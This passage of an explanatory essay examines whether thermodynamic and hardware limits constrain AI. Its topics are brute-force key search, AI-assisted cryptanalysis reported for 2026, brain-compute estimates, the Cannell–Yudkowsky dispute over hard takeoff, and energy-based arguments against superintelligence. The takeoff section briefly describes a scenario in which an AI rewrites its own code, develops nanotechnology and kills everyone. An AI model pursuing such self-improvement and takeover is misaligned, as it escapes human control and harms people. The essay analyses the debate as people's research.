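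Landauer's bound would not apply to a reversible computer, but the computer would have to run slowly to save energy. Suppose each machine could test a trillion keys a second at full speed, using about kT per key at 3.2 kelvin. To search all 256-bit keys with the energy the Sun gives off in its lifetime, each machine would have to slow down to about 20 keys a second. Finishing within that lifetime would then take more machines than there are atoms in the Sun. The search would still be hopeless, but the argument would now depend on the number and speed of the machines instead of Landauer's bound.

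Quantum computers can find a key in fewer trials. In 1996 the computer scientist Lov Grover found a method that searches N possibilities in about (π/4)√N steps. The machine starts in a combination of all N keys, each with an "amplitude" of 1/√N. The square of a key's amplitude is the probability that measuring the machine will give that key. Each step runs the cipher on the whole combination and flips the sign of the right key's amplitude. It then replaces every amplitude a with twice the average amplitude minus a.

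With four keys, all the amplitudes start at ½. After the flip, the right key's amplitude is −½ and the average is ¼. The reflection turns the three wrong amplitudes into 0 and the right one into 1, so a measurement gives the right key after a single step. With more keys, each step adds only about 2/√N to the right amplitude at first, so the search needs on the order of √N steps.

For a 256-bit key, this means about 2.7 × 10³⁸ steps instead of 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ trials. With one erasure per step at room temperature, the search would need only about 210 terawatt-hours, less than an ordinary search for a 128-bit key, so the argument about the Sun fails against such a machine. Time is the better defence, because the steps must run one after another. At a billion steps a second, which is very generous, one machine would need 8 × 10²¹ years, and sharing the work among a hundred machines makes it only ten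 times faster. Schneier thought that even a "mythical quantum computer" could not search that many keys. He seems to be right, though not because of the minimum energy he calculated. Bennett and three colleagues proved in 1997 that no quantum method that can only test keys can do much better than Grover's. Their proof doesn't apply if the cipher has some structure to exploit.

A machine at temperature T that erases at least one bit for each of the N keys it tries must give off, on average, at least N kT ln 2 of heat. For an ordinary search through 256-bit keys, that is more energy than any attacker could obtain, however intelligent. This limit rules out only that method of attack, and a more intelligent attacker would presumably look for another.

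### What AI did to encryption in 2026

The inference from "nobody can guess the key" to "AI cannot break encryption" is weakest for public-key systems, in which anyone can lock a message with a published key but only the owner of the matching private key can unlock it. In RSA, the oldest widely used system, the published key contains the product of two secret prime numbers. Anyone who can factor that product can work out the private key, and mathematicians have known for decades how to factor numbers without trying every possible factor.

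In a 1999 essay, Schneier wrote that 2048-bit public keys had the "same sort of property" as 256-bit symmetric keys, although the energy argument never applied to public keys. In 2009 he noted that public keys are different. Standards bodies rate a 2048-bit RSA key as weaker than a 128-bit symmetric key.

*Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Stephen Weis set a factoring record in September 2026. He used Anthropic's Claude to adapt existing factoring software for graphics chips (GPUs), and factored an 896-bit challenge number in ten days. Trying every possible prime factor would have taken more than 10¹³⁰ trials. If each trial erased one bit, the minimum energy would be over 10¹⁰⁹ joules, far more than the mc² of all the matter in the observable universe. Weis used about 30 GPU-years, or roughly 10¹² joules if each chip drew a kilowatt. The physics was correct, but it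 gave the minimum for a method nobody would use, which was nearly a hundred orders of magnitude more energy than Weis needed. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) still put 2048-bit keys beyond the reach of ordinary computers.

Weis used Claude to speed up a known method, but other results that year involved new methods. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the agents, working with cryptographers, had found two ways to reduce the computation needed to attack 1024-bit RSA, one concerning forged signatures and the other factoring. Keys of this length are left over from older systems, and keys of at least 2048 bits remain secure despite these results.

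In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had already described two other advances. One halved the effective key size of HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that no production system used. Halving a key's effective length reduces the number of trials to its square root, the same saving as Grover's method but without a quantum computer. The other was a faster attack on a version of AES weakened from ten rounds to seven. Human Progress' *AI model finds new flaws in weakened encryption* puts the speed-up over earlier human work at 200 to 1,000 times. The attack doesn't carry over to the full cipher, and even if it did, a thousandfold speed-up would take only about ten bits off the effective length of a 256-bit key.

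The strongest evidence came on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had discovered weaknesses in part of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are mathematical, so they existed long before anyone noticed them. The companies did not name any algorithm or publish their methods. They described no immediate threat to the public, but they are moving their own systems to new standards by mid-2027 instead of several years from now.

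These "post-quantum" standards replace the public-key systems that a large quantum computer could break, and they rest on different mathematics without the same weaknesses. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, as advising people to assume that the advisory covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves, which are both public-key methods. Both the standards and his advice suggest that the problem lies in public-key systems and not in AES.

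Outsiders can't easily judge how serious the weaknesses are. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported on 3 December that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The companies' statement two days later doesn't contradict them, because finding a weakness is not the same as reading people's messages. But the statement does refute the general claim that AI can do nothing against the encryption people rely on. In June, Fortnow described codes as still unbreakable, which was a fair report of what anyone had managed in public but didn't follow from any law of physics.

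The new standards are subject to this kind of research too. In the week of the joint statement, Anthropic also published four papers on the mathematics behind two of them. One gives a better quantum attack, but it would still need many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). The other three support the standards' security. The number of operations is reassuring, but as with Schneier's counter, the reassurance depends on nobody finding a better method. For some secrets that has to hold for decades, because adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later, as the US National Security Agency warned in its December advisory.

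## Landauer's bound, the human brain and sudden takeoff

An ordinary search for an encryption key erases at least one bit per key, but nobody knows how many erasures thinking takes. Two writers have nevertheless used Landauer's bound and the human brain's energy use to draw conclusions about AI. Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used them to estimate how much computing power would be enough to match the brain. Jacob Cannell, a programmer who writes about neuroscience and AI, used them to argue against a hard takeoff, meaning a rise from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI within hours to months.

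### A cap on what the brain computes

Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, was part of an effort to forecast when AI will be able to do what people do. It measures computing power in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers. Carlsmith tried several methods to estimate how many FLOP/s the brain's abilities require. One of them, the "limit method", starts from the brain's energy use.

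The quantum limits on computing speed were no help, since the memory of a one-kilogram computer that reached them would look like "a thermonuclear explosion". Landauer's bound gives a far lower figure. The brain runs at about 310 kelvin, where kT ln 2 is 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and most estimates put its power at 10 to 20 watts. If all 20 watts went into erasing bits at the minimum energy, the brain could erase

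20 / (3.0 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

The true number must be lower, because about 40 per cent of the brain's energy goes into work other than signalling. Cool air around the head makes no difference, because the brain's heat leaves through the blood and skull, which are at body temperature.

Converting a limit on erasures into a limit on arithmetic requires knowing how many bits each operation erases. An ordinary computer that combines two 8-bit numbers into one and discards the originals erases at least eight bits. At eight erasures per operation, the brain's energy would allow about 9 × 10²⁰ operations a second. The intermediate steps of a calculation also erase bits. According to one study that Carlsmith cites, the most efficient digital multipliers erase about 8n² bits to multiply two n-bit numbers, or 512 bits for 8-bit numbers. This lowers the limit to about 10¹⁹ multiplications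 a second.

These figures assume that the brain works like a digital computer. Carlsmith illustrates the problem with an analogy to a bridge. Suppose every brick in a bridge needs a pound of mortar, and the builders of the old bridge used 100,000 pounds. If the old bridge is made of brick, 100,000 bricks will be enough for a new one, but if it is made of steel, we can't work out the number of bricks from the amount of mortar. In the same way, a limit on how many bits the brain erases limits the arithmetic needed to match it only if the brain does at most about one operation's worth of useful work per bit erased. Physics does not guarantee this, because a reversible computer could do a great deal of work with hardly any erasures.

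Carlsmith collected two kinds of argument for this bridging assumption. One is that useful thinking throws information away. When a rock flies at someone's head, trillions of photons reach the eye, and the brain must reduce them to a decision to dodge left or right. The other is that the brain's machinery is much too wasteful to be reversible. A single nerve impulse in the cortex releases 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ kT. Even one molecule of ATP, the fuel cells run on, releases about 25 kT, and the brain can use at most about 2 × 10²⁰ of them a second. The computer scientist Paul Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do the equivalent of one floating-point operation, which would cap it at 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

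Carlsmith found the second kind of argument stronger, but noted that it barely uses Landauer's bound. It infers a limit on what brain cells compute from the energy they are known to use. He concluded that this was not "a hard physical limit imposing a clean upper bound". He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain, which is nearly seven orders of magnitude below the cap. He based this mainly on counting synapses (the junctions between neurons) and the signals that pass through them. He put the chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10 per cent. All these figures assume the right software, which he warned might be very hard to write or train.

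### What four experts made of the cap

Carlsmith discussed the calculation with several experts, and Open Philanthropy published notes from the conversations. The physicist Jared Kaplan, then at Johns Hopkins University, called the cap reasonable but very loose. In *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan* (2020), he compares it to using the world's population as an upper limit on the number of fraudulent votes in a US presidential election. He still thought it useful for answering people who say nobody has any idea how much the brain computes, or that matching it would take a detailed simulation of its biophysics.

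Jess Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, was very convinced by the cap on erasures. *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020) also reports that he was willing to extend the argument to a cap on FLOP/s, provided that a digital computer can simulate the brain's computation with modest overhead. He would have found it "fairly shocking" if it could not.

Michael Frank, a specialist in reversible computing, accepted the cap on erasures but was reluctant to go further, because so little is known about which brain processes matter for thought. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, he thought slow chemical reactions close to equilibrium might play some part while releasing less than kT per operation. A count of erasures would miss these reactions. He leaned weakly towards the view that a digital model of thinking could leave them out.

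David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute had the most technical reservations. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), he accepted the cap as a first back-of-the-envelope estimate, but said that no physics journal would publish it. Landauer's bound concerns the drop in entropy at each step of a calculation, while the brain constantly takes in new information and its entropy hardly changes overall. A rigorous calculation would be a large research project. Wolpert also doubted that reversible computing can save energy, because reusing the machine requires erasing what it has stored. Bennett's method largely answers this, since it leaves only the input and the answer to erase. Riedel pointed out that for most interesting computations these are tiny compared with the intermediate results.

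Kaplan, Riedel and Wolpert all expected the brain to be very far from the limit. If they are right, Carlsmith's cap is loose but still valid, since it holds however inefficient the brain is. Cannell's argument would fail, because it requires the brain to be close to the limit.

### Cannell's case against a hard takeoff

Cannell's main opponent was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for many years that superhuman AI is likely to kill everyone. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky wrote that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature allows. He attributed this to neurons having to pump thousands of ions back across their membranes before they can fire again. Half a million is 5.7 orders of magnitude, which Cannell rounds to six.

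In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), Cannell explained how this number affects the speed of takeoff. If the brain is six orders of magnitude from the practical limits, hardware could become about a million times more efficient after AI has matched the brain. This would take perhaps two decades at the usual pace, but AI that designs its own hardware might do it much faster, causing a hard takeoff. If the brain is already close to the limits, engineers will have used up most of the possible improvement by the time they match it, so any takeoff will be slower. Elsewhere Cannell argued that a slow takeoff would also give people many attempts at making AI safe, whereas Yudkowsky expects only one.

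Cannell estimated that an ordinary computer doing the brain's work would need a minimum of roughly 0.1 to 1 watt for the wiring and about the same again for the synapses. He put the brain's actual power at around 10 watts, which would be within an order of magnitude or so of that minimum.

He used this against Yudkowsky in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (April 2023), and a long argument followed on the forum LessWrong. In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had been impressed by Cannell's analysis but could not judge it, offered a prize for examining it. He would not decide who was right, but entries had to engage seriously with the technical claims and move the debate forward. Arguments about whether those claims ruled out a takeoff did not count.

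### Reliable bits

Cannell starts with the energy of a single bit. At room temperature, Landauer's bound, kT ln 2, is about 0.018 electronvolts (an electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules). *Brain Efficiency* treats this figure as useless in practice, because a computer's bits must stay as they are set. If an energy barrier of height E holds a bit in place, the chance that random heat carries it over is about e^(−E/kT) per attempt. A barrier of 0.1 electronvolts gives an error rate of about 2 per cent, and a barrier of 1 electronvolt gives less than one error in 10¹⁶. Cannell therefore took 1 electronvolt, more than fifty times Landauer's bound, as the energy of a reliable bit and 0.1 electronvolts as the energy of an unreliable one.

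The pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil disputed this in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023). A machine has to supply the energy of the barrier, but it can recover part of that energy when it erases the bit. Only kT ln 2 has to be lost as heat, however reliable the bit is. One of Cannell's sources for the higher figure was a paper by Frank, which assumes in the passage that gives the figure that all the energy is lost, but later explains that some of it is recoverable.

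Cannell replied that he had cited three other sources, including Landauer's 1961 paper, and that every conventional chip does lose all of the energy. He added that kT ln 2 applies only to an erasure that takes infinitely long or fails half the time.

In the glass bead experiment, slow erasure released less than a tenth of the barrier's energy as heat and still usually left the bead in the right well, so the barrier's height does not determine the heat. Cannell's remark about failing half the time is also mistaken. A procedure that leaves the bit in the wrong state half the time has erased nothing, so its minimum heat is zero. As the procedure becomes more reliable, the minimum rises towards kT ln 2 but does not exceed it.

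He was right about speed, though, since faster pushes on the bead released more heat. An electron responds far more quickly than a bead in water, but fast erasure takes extra energy in electronics too. DaemonicSigil worked out the trade-off in a second post, *time and energy costs to erase a bit* (2023). Cannell objected that the calculation gave an average over many bits, while a logic circuit has to erase a particular bit at a particular moment. But a chip's heat comes from an enormous number of erasures, so the average is the right quantity for a claim about energy efficiency.

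### Wires

Cannell's second step applies the energy of a bit to wiring. *Brain Efficiency* treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, roughly the quantum wavelength of an electron with an energy of 1 electronvolt. Each tile copies its bit to the next, and each copy loses the energy of one bit. Sending one bit one millimetre therefore takes about 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) with reliable bits and about 10 with unreliable ones. Wires on chips lose similar amounts, which Cannell took as strong support for the model. His figures imply that the brain has about a billion metres of wiring, carrying ten bits a second on average, which is how he got 0.1 to 1 watt.

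DaemonicSigil objected that moving a bit is not the same as erasing it. A hard disk drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell had allowed for signals that lose almost no energy, sent as light or through superconductors, but considered both impractical inside a chip. Light, for example, has a wavelength about a thousand times that of the electrons, so optical components are too bulky.

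Ege Erdil suggested comparing Cannell's minimum with the losses in an ordinary cable, but doubted that the cable would lose less. Another pseudonymous participant, spxtr, did the calculation, which Gietelink Oldenziel reprinted in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023). A signal of 1 watt at 5 gigahertz loses just over 90 per cent of its power as heat in 100 metres of a standard rigid coaxial cable. The cable could still carry about 160 billion bits a second, according to Claude Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel. Dividing the heat by the number of bits and by the length gives about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's lowest figure. Even a hundred times more noise would hardly change the result.

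The calculation shows that electrical wires have no general minimum loss per nanometre. It doesn't show that chip wires could do as well as this kind of cable, which is far too thick for a chip. According to spxtr, chip wires lose as much as they do because of a wide range of engineering constraints.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, explained in his summary of the dispute why it is wrong to model a wire as tiles. Copying a bit onto another bit of unknown value takes a minimum amount of energy because it reduces four possible combinations (00, 01, 10 and 11) to two (00 and 11). If the voltage at one end of a 100-micrometre wire is raised over a tenth of a nanosecond, the signal crosses the wire in about a hundredth of that time, so the voltage rises along the whole length at once. The tiles never hold different values, so the number of combinations never falls and Landauer's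 argument doesn't apply. Byrnes also pointed out that a wire's resistance, capacitance and inductance per unit length determine its electrical behaviour, so an engineer doesn't also need to know the wavelength of its electrons.

The standard formulas also show that Cannell's figure matched real chips by coincidence. A typical chip wire has a capacitance C of about 0.2 picofarads per millimetre, and charging it to a voltage V stores an energy of ½CV². At 1 volt this is 100 femtojoules per millimetre, the same as Cannell's estimate, but at 0.1 volts it is 1 femtojoule per millimetre, a tenth of the minimum his model gives.

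### Synapses

The third step concerns synapses. Cannell compared what a synapse does with an operation in an artificial neural network, where the program multiplies a signal by a stored number called a weight. The brain does this in analog form, which means that the number of charged particles crossing the synapse represents the size of the result. Random variation blurs that number, so precision takes many particles. If N particles take part and each goes astray with probability p, the precision in bits is

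b = log₂N − ½ log₂(2πe N p(1 − p)).

At the brain's working voltage of about 70 millivolts, p is around 0.06, so 2πe p(1 − p) is almost exactly 1 and the formula simplifies to b = ½ log₂N. Eight bits of precision therefore require 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, particles, and each additional bit quadruples that number. Each particle needs a little under 0.1 electronvolts, so one 8-bit multiplication needs about 6,000 electronvolts. Cannell attributed 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ such operations per second to the brain, which would require roughly 0.1 to 1 watt in total.

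Cannell assumed eight bits partly because artificial networks need five to eight bits per weight to learn, but he also cited measurements that put the average synapse in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, at around five. Five bits would take about 1,000 particles and 100 electronvolts, sixty-four times less than eight bits would. Cannell accepted that most synapses are less precise than eight bits, but expected the most precise ones to account for most of the energy.

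Yudkowsky raised a different objection in the comments on the prize announcement. Each signal across a synapse involves about 10,000 molecules of neurotransmitter, and thousands of ions enter the neuron before it pumps them out again. All of these movements are irreversible, and he did not see how such a system could be within even three orders of magnitude of maximum efficiency. Cannell answered that a synapse also has to store its weight and adjust it during learning, so it would be wasteful only if it did something as simple as comparing two bits. Yudkowsky replied that this still didn't explain why so much redundancy was necessary.

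Cannell's formula explains it for a device that computes in analog form with eight bits of precision, but doesn't explain why a computer would have to work that way. DaemonicSigil pointed out that the laws of physics don't require it. A digital machine that multiplies two 8-bit numbers and then discards both erases 16 bits. The minimum energy for erasing a bit is just under 0.02 electronvolts, so the minimum for all 16 is less than 0.32 electronvolts.

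### One multiplication and five energies

DaemonicSigil's figure is almost 20,000 times smaller than Cannell's. They disagree mostly about what to count, which is easier to see with some intermediate cases. The last row uses Carlsmith's figures for the V100, an AI chip from 2017.

| What the energy covers | Electronvolts |
|---|---|
| Erasing both 8-bit inputs at Landauer's bound | under 0.32 |
| All 512 erasures in an ordinary digital multiplier, at Landauer's bound | about 9 |
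| The same 512 erasures at Cannell's 1 electronvolt per reliable bit | about 500 |
| Cannell's analog synapse | about 6,000 |
| One operation on a V100, with everything else the chip does | about 19 million |

The lowest figure assumes that the multiplier erases nothing while computing its answer, which requires reversible logic. The second row needs only ordinary logic, but the machine would have to recover nearly all the energy of its barriers, which conventional chips don't. The third row accepts all of Cannell's requirements for reliable bits and leaves out the wiring, and its figure is still one-twelfth of his figure for a synapse.

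The choice of row also accounts for Yudkowsky's six orders of magnitude. If each of the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiplications a second took 0.32 electronvolts, they would need 5 to 50 microwatts. The brain's 10 watts is 200,000 to 2 million times more, a range that includes Yudkowsky's half a million. Yudkowsky compared the brain with the thermodynamic limit, while Cannell compared it with a particular kind of machine. But Cannell made a fair point about the larger gap. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a computer a million times more efficient than the brain would have only 0.06 electronvolts for each operation, enough for three erasures, so it would have to be almost entirely reversible.

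Estimates for computer chips vary in the same way. Cannell put the graphics chips of 2021 within one or two orders of magnitude of their practical limits. Carlsmith estimated that digital computers use five to six orders of magnitude more energy than Landauer's bound for each bit they erase, and that the V100 uses nine orders of magnitude more than the bound for each floating-point operation. These figures are compatible because each compares the chips with a different minimum. A statement about headroom means little unless it specifies the limit and the unit of work.

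### The outcome of the contest

Gietelink Oldenziel announced the result in July 2023, after more than a hundred detailed comments. Erdil, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Byrnes won $150 each. Cannell himself paid part of the prize money, along with Eli Tyre and Gietelink Oldenziel.

All four winners had criticised Cannell's claims or pressed him on them, but the prize was for novel and substantive arguments, and the judge described himself as a layman. The judge's change of mind is more telling. He had been sympathetic enough to Cannell's view to give a talk on it, and he ended up much more sceptical. He now thought the model of wires as tiles was probably invalid, though he still found much of Cannell's writing on the design of brains and computers sensible and important.

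### The limit of conventional computers

Cannell's main defence was that his critics had misread the scope of his claim. *Brain Efficiency* says near the beginning that it concerns "non-exotic, irreversible computers", which include the brain and every chip now used for AI. Cannell agreed that a reversible computer could eventually be more efficient than the brain. But he regarded reversible computing as a field with one serious researcher and a few graduate students, and expected such machines to be large, slow and extremely sensitive to noise. He also argued that Yudkowsky must have had conventional computers in mind, because ion pumping would be irrelevant to a comparison with a reversible machine.

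Cannell was also arguing against a particular scenario, which he attributed to Yudkowsky. In it, an AI not much smarter than a person runs on ordinary graphics chips and repeatedly rewrites its own code until it is many orders of magnitude more efficient. It then develops nanotechnology and kills everyone. One commenter who had questioned Cannell at length described the target as an AI that makes itself a million times more intelligent overnight, on the computer where its developers are training it. Cannell compared himself to someone who calculates that an upcoming nuclear test will not set the atmosphere on fire. That person does not have to prove that no future technology could ever do so.

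This is a reasonable way to limit a claim, and Gietelink Oldenziel at first thought that DaemonicSigil had failed to engage with it. But it doesn't fix the account of wires, since spxtr's cable is neither reversible nor exotic. Limiting the claim also weakens the argument. Nobody can invent a way around the second law of thermodynamics, so a proof that the brain is close to a thermodynamic limit would hold for any future AI, however clever, whereas a limit of conventional hardware holds only until someone builds something unconventional. DaemonicSigil observed that Cannell's argument depends on future inventors never making light or superconductors practical inside a chip, and never finding a third method.

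Cannell did not always distinguish the two claims. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* states that biology is "incredibly thermodynamically efficient" and that no superintelligence will build nanotechnology much more efficient than living cells "unless/until they can rewrite the laws of physics". A commenter complained that he often wrote "thermodynamic efficiency limits" when describing the limits of present technology. Cannell called the point fair and said he should at least write "limits for conventional computation". With that correction, the argument becomes an engineering forecast, which may be good over a few years but is less certain than the word "thermodynamic" made it seem.

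### Better software and more chips

Even if Cannell was right about conventional hardware and no chip will ever use less energy than the brain for the same operations, an AI could still improve by getting more out of each operation. If it finds a way to solve a problem in a thousandth of the steps, it needs a thousandth of the energy on the same chip, with no change in the energy per erasure. The scenario Cannell wanted to refute begins with an AI rewriting its code, and a limit on hardware does not address that stage.

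Cannell argued separately that if the brain's cells are efficient, its learning methods probably are too, because evolution shaped both over the same period. He called this argument about software softer and less quantitative than the one about hardware, and relied partly on his earlier prediction that larger neural networks would keep improving. Other commenters replied that people differ far more in ability than in the energy their brains use, which suggests that the brain's software is not close to any limit. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a later analysis, estimates that software could improve by about twelve orders of magnitude, a rough extrapolation that no law of physics rules out.

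More hardware is another way around the limit. The brain has to run on about 20 watts and fit inside a skull, while a company that wants more computing power can build another data centre. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* objected that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. Cannell replied that this takes time, because Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could not produce a million of its best chips in a year or quickly expand its output many times over. His reply was a good argument against an overnight takeoff in 2023, but it concerns factories and supply chains rather than physical limits, and a takeoff that lasts months would leave more time to buy or build chips.

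The brain's efficiency does little to limit how much thinking computers could do in total. The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts, which is as much power as 2.8 billion human brains use. If computers needed a thousand times more energy than the brain for the same work, that power could still run the equivalent of nearly three million brains. One commenter on the prize announcement noted that the electricity for an AI as capable as a person and a thousand times less efficient would cost less than the minimum wage. Byrnes, who did more than most to refute the claim about wires, wrote in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023) that he did not think the question directly mattered for the danger from AI.

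Some of Cannell's own figures support the same conclusion. He calculated that a brain sped up about a million times would use around 10 megawatts. Packed into a skull, it would be hotter than the surface of the Sun, but 10 megawatts is modest for a data centre, which can spread its machines out to cool them, though this requires longer wires. In a comment on *Brain Efficiency*, he estimated that about 1,000 graphics chips would be enough to run 1,000 copies of a brain-sized network at roughly a kilowatt each, if people knew the brain's remaining secrets. He considered the energy unimportant in that case, because human workers cost tens of thousands of times more than the energy they use, and wrote that the real constraint was knowledge of algorithms.

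## Energy and chip limits as proof that superintelligence will not come

Cannell used the brain's energy efficiency to argue that superhuman AI would arrive slowly. Others have argued from energy use or chip design that it will not arrive at all, at least on computers like today's. One argument rests on an estimate that a superintelligence would need more power than any country can supply. Another is that AI chips have almost stopped improving.

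### The Erasi equation

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, estimate the power as a product of four factors:

E_ASI = E_brain × f × G × s.

They call this the Erasi equation, short for Energy Requirement for Artificial SuperIntelligence.

| Factor | Meaning | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| E_brain | Power of one human brain | 12 watts | Measurement |
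| f | Energy a computer needs for the brain's work, relative to the brain | 2.7 × 10¹³ | A brain simulation on a supercomputer |
| G | Number of brains to match | 8 × 10⁹ | World population |
| s | Margin by which to beat them | 3 | A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's |

The result is 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, about 2 per cent of the Sun's total output and more than six trillion times the generating capacity of the United States (1.2 × 10¹² watts in 2022). If a superintelligence has to outdo only one person, G is 1 and the result is 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, still about 800 times US capacity. Stiefel and Coggan conclude that, under any reasonable assumptions, a superintelligence would need orders of magnitude more power than a large industrial country.

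None of the four factors is a physical limit. G and s depend on how superintelligence is defined, and f describes one program on one computer. The paper appeals to the thermodynamics of computation and dismisses reversible computing as probably too slow, but its calculation does not use Landauer's bound, so every number in the table would be the same if the bound were a thousand times higher or lower.

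### A supercomputer simulating a mouse

The value of f comes from the Blue Brain Project, which built detailed simulations of the mouse brain. Simulating one second of activity in 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts for more than eight hours. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so simulating one the same way would draw 2.7 gigawatts. Stiefel and Coggan put this at 9 × 10⁸ times the brain's 12 watts. They then multiplied by 30,000 because the simulation ran that many times slower than a real brain.

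The division is wrong. 2.7 gigawatts is 2.25 × 10⁸ times 12 watts, so f and both results are four times too high. After correction, the single-brain case is still about 200 times US capacity.

The choice of program matters far more. By the paper's figures, a simulated human brain would need about 4 × 10²³ operations for each second of thought, about 400 million times the 10¹⁵ that Carlsmith thought would probably be enough. The simulation needs so many because it is meant to reproduce the biology of neurons, not to solve problems efficiently. Estimating the energy needed to add two numbers by simulating the electrons in a pocket calculator would produce a similar overestimate.

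The computer was also inefficient by current standards. It performed about 5 billion operations per joule, while the H100, a leading AI chip released in 2022, performs about 1.4 trillion per joule in less precise arithmetic, according to *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). If Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ is right and someone writes the right software, H100s running at full speed could do the work of one brain on about 700 watts. Beating one person threefold would take 2 kilowatts, and beating a million people threefold would take 2 gigawatts. Beating all eight billion threefold would take about 17 terawatts, roughly the world's total energy use. That would remain out of reach on H100s, but few people would say that an AI has to outthink all of humanity combined by a factor of three to count as superintelligent.

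Stiefel and Coggan anticipated part of this objection. They agree that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but insist that "the same amount of computation has to be carried out", and they reject clever programming as a way around this. The whole estimate depends on this bridging assumption, which no law of physics supports. They also allow that leaving out biological detail might save a factor of 1,000, but say this would reduce the problem without solving it. In the single-brain case, however, a thousandth of 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts is 0.97 terawatts, which is less than US capacity even before correcting the division. Their concession contradicts the claim about "any reasonable set of assumptions".

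Using the published value of f, doing the work of one brain would take about 320 terawatts, nearly 6,000 times the average power used by all the world's data centres in 2025. Yet in November 2026 Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Stiefel and Coggan would probably not accept this as a counterexample, since they exclude success in limited domains, and superintelligence has not arrived. But the proof makes it much harder to believe that demanding intellectual work needs anywhere near as much computation as a detailed brain simulation.

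Stiefel and Coggan's preprint, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, stated that the energy use of present-day chips "will prevent" superintelligence and called this a "hard limit". The abstract of the published version calls it "a significant if not insurmountable barrier". Both abstracts end with the narrower claim that superintelligence is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future on current computer architectures, and both suggest imitating biology as a possible solution. A hard physical limit would have no solution, so the published wording is better. But the published discussion still says that an AI takeover will probably never happen "without significant changes in the physics of computation", although the design of computers is what would have to change.

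### The cost of moving data

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, has made a different argument, based on the chips themselves. Around 2020, in a comment on LessWrong as tim_dettmers, he wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be "physically impossible with classical computers". By AGI he meant human-level intelligence that doesn't make silly mistakes. He listed several limits:

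- No component can be smaller than an atom.
- A given area of chip can shed only so much heat.
- Manufacturing defects become more likely as components shrink.
- Signals cannot travel faster than light.
- Larger memories are slower.

He expected chips to hit all of these "within a couple of years", after which AI models would not improve much. He thought two more orders of magnitude were realistic and called anything beyond that "wishful thinking".

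That deadline passed several years ago, and chips and models kept improving. The limits on atoms and light are real, but Dettmers didn't say in the comment how far chips were from each limit or how fast they were approaching it. Without those numbers, a physical limit can't be used to predict a date. Dettmers added that he would broadly agree with a colleague's less sceptical forecast if AGI only had to solve problems better than humans on average and could make stupid mistakes.

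Dettmers's essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, published on 10 December 2025, explains the mechanism in more detail. A chip has to move numbers from memory to the circuits that do arithmetic. As transistors shrink, arithmetic becomes more efficient much faster than moving data does. Dettmers illustrates this with caches, the small memories on a chip that hold data it will need soon. The larger caches use the same technology as the smallest one but are slower because signals travel farther. He writes that a designer could easily fit enough circuits on a chip for 10¹⁹ operations per second, but memory could not supply data fast enough to keep them busy.

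Ho and colleagues give typical energies that support him. One 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules, while fetching one bit from main memory takes about 5,000. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes about 80,000 femtojoules, more than 500 times as much as one operation. When a language model writes a word for one user, the chip typically fetches each weight it needs and uses it for one multiplication and one addition, so almost all the energy goes into fetching. If the chip serves 256 users at once, it can fetch each weight once and use it 256 times, so fetching and arithmetic take about the same energy. Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the energy for fetching by another factor of four.

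So Dettmers is right that moving data is a serious constraint, but how serious depends on the software. It is also an engineering constraint, because electrical wires have no general minimum loss per millimetre, as the dispute over Cannell's argument showed. Dettmers adds that the cost of moving data grows with the square of the distance. The delay along a plain wire does grow that way, but the energy per bit grows only in proportion to the wire's length.

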